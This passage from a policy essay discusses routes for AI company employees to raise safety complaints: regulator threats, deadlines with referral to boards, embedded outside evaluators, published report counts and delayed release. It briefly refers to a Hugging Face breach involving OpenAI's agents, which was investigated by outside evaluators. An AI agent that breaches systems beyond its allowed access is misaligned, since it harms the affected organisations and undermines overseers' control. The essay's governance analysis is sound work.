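| A regulator who always acts | 4.8 | 6.8 | Delay | Delay |
| A regulator who acts half the time | 2.4 | 4.4 | Release | Delay |

Even an unreliable regulator can therefore influence managers who half believe the complaint. Managers may also underestimate the benefit of listening to it. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face breach "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Better monitoring beforehand might well have cost less.

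### Deadlines with automatic referral

Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators report their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. Although they don't propose it, a company could use the same steps for employees' complaints, with a deadline for each step, so that nobody has to risk going over a manager's head.

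American law on retaliation claims offers a precedent for letting a complainant go elsewhere after a set time. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor but could go to federal court after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A complaint about a launch would need a deadline of a few days.

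It is hard to decide when a complaint is unresolved. If any written reply counts as resolving it, managers can send the kind of courteous letter that many dissenting diplomats received. Gitau and colleagues see a similar problem in the bill, which protects warnings about a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. They fear that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

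If the employee decides, the strongest objection is that people will file complaints strategically. An employee might file one to delay a rival team's project, or on hearing that they were likely to be dismissed. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. This would help honest employees, but also those who time a complaint to avoid punishment. In the example above, a threat worth 4.8 makes the company delay whether the complaint is right or wrong. A technical reviewer from outside both teams could reject weak complaints within a few days, but the company would have to find one whom employees trusted.

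Regulators may also fail to act on good complaints. Harry Markopolos, one of the people in Beri and Baker's sample, warned the Securities and Exchange Commission about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud for years before it collapsed in 2008. Beri and Baker found that the fear that nobody would act commonly deterred people from reporting, and they recommend an AI whistleblower office with enough staff and money to process reports. Officials can also reject cases on technicalities. Gitau and colleagues cite complaints from senators that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

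Referral to the board avoids some of these problems because directors can stop a launch and already have access to company secrets. But it adds little fear of exposure if they side with management. It would work mainly by giving a good argument a more senior reader, as Donald McHenry did for the officers who opposed seating the Khmer Rouge.

### An evaluator with a desk in the building

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with access similar to what the company's own safety researchers have, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings. They expect employees might tell evaluators things in conversation that they had not raised with management. An evaluator could also check a complaint against the company's own records, which a reporter with a leaked memo usually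 can't do.

So far the companies have largely set the terms of outside investigations. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company gave METR and Redwood data on only one week of its agents' operation before and during the Hugging Face breach. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluators couldn't query the model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the evaluators' report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. To its credit, OpenAI allowed extra visits, which extended the work from two days to six.

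In a White House accord of September 2026, AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Writing about the accord, Turner, Scorah and Koch object that a company in a voluntary scheme "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it.

An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften bad findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before they join a company they have assessed, and having them disclose conflicts of interest. They acknowledge that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluator can't see. The dismissals at OpenAI give employees more reason to do so.

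An evaluator would be a much better recipient for complaints if the company could not cut off the evaluator's access after a bad report. Sayidali and colleagues warn that AI companies' terms of service now let them do this to outside testers. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover anyone with access to a company's unreleased systems under a written agreement. Koch co-wrote both proposals, so they are not independent endorsements.

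### Published counts and summaries

On its campaign page *AI Companies*, AIWI asks companies to publish how many whistleblowing reports they receive, how they resolve them, and what happens to the people who made them. A company could do this without revealing technical secrets. AIWI cites a study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics. On AIWI's scorecard, no leading AI company is credited with publishing outcomes, though the scorecard may be out of date. The Information has since reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI improved their whistleblower policies. It also reported that one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

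The best objection is that nobody knows what count would be good. AIWI itself warns that a low count is not necessarily good. It quotes an anonymous AI employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, and people who expect this will keep the count low by not reporting. It also cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines. That may simply be because well-run companies attract more reports and break fewer rules. If journalists treated a high count as a scandal, managers would have a reason to discourage complaints or reclassify them as ordinary questions.

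Counts of reports also put very little pressure on any one decision. An ignored complaint about a launch might raise the count from 40 to 41. A summary of the complaint would create more pressure, but colleagues could often work out who had complained. Counts are probably most useful for checking, over several years, whether employees use a reporting route at all.

### Delayed release

A company could instead agree to publish complaints and its replies after a fixed delay, which would give it time to fix any weakness the complaints described. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be too long, because the models and many of the executives would have changed by then. A delay closer to the three months that Charnock and colleagues suggest for evaluators' reports seems more sensible. Anthropic fixed the monitoring bug in a day, and executives who expect to still be in their jobs three months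 later have a reason to care how their replies will look.

The most serious objection is that managers would write fewer risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues describe how a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They think AI companies may be reluctant to show evaluators board minutes and incident reports for the same reason. A company that withholds documents could easily stop writing them, and the private meetings of the Fed's governors may have been a similar response to publication. This could itself be dangerous at an AI company, since engineers need written assessments to learn from earlier mistakes.

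Requiring companies to assess certain risks in writing before each launch would limit the damage, because managers could not avoid publication by writing nothing down, though they could still make the assessments bland. Some weaknesses would also take more than three months to fix, and companies would have to keep those secret even though outsiders might have the most reason to worry about them.
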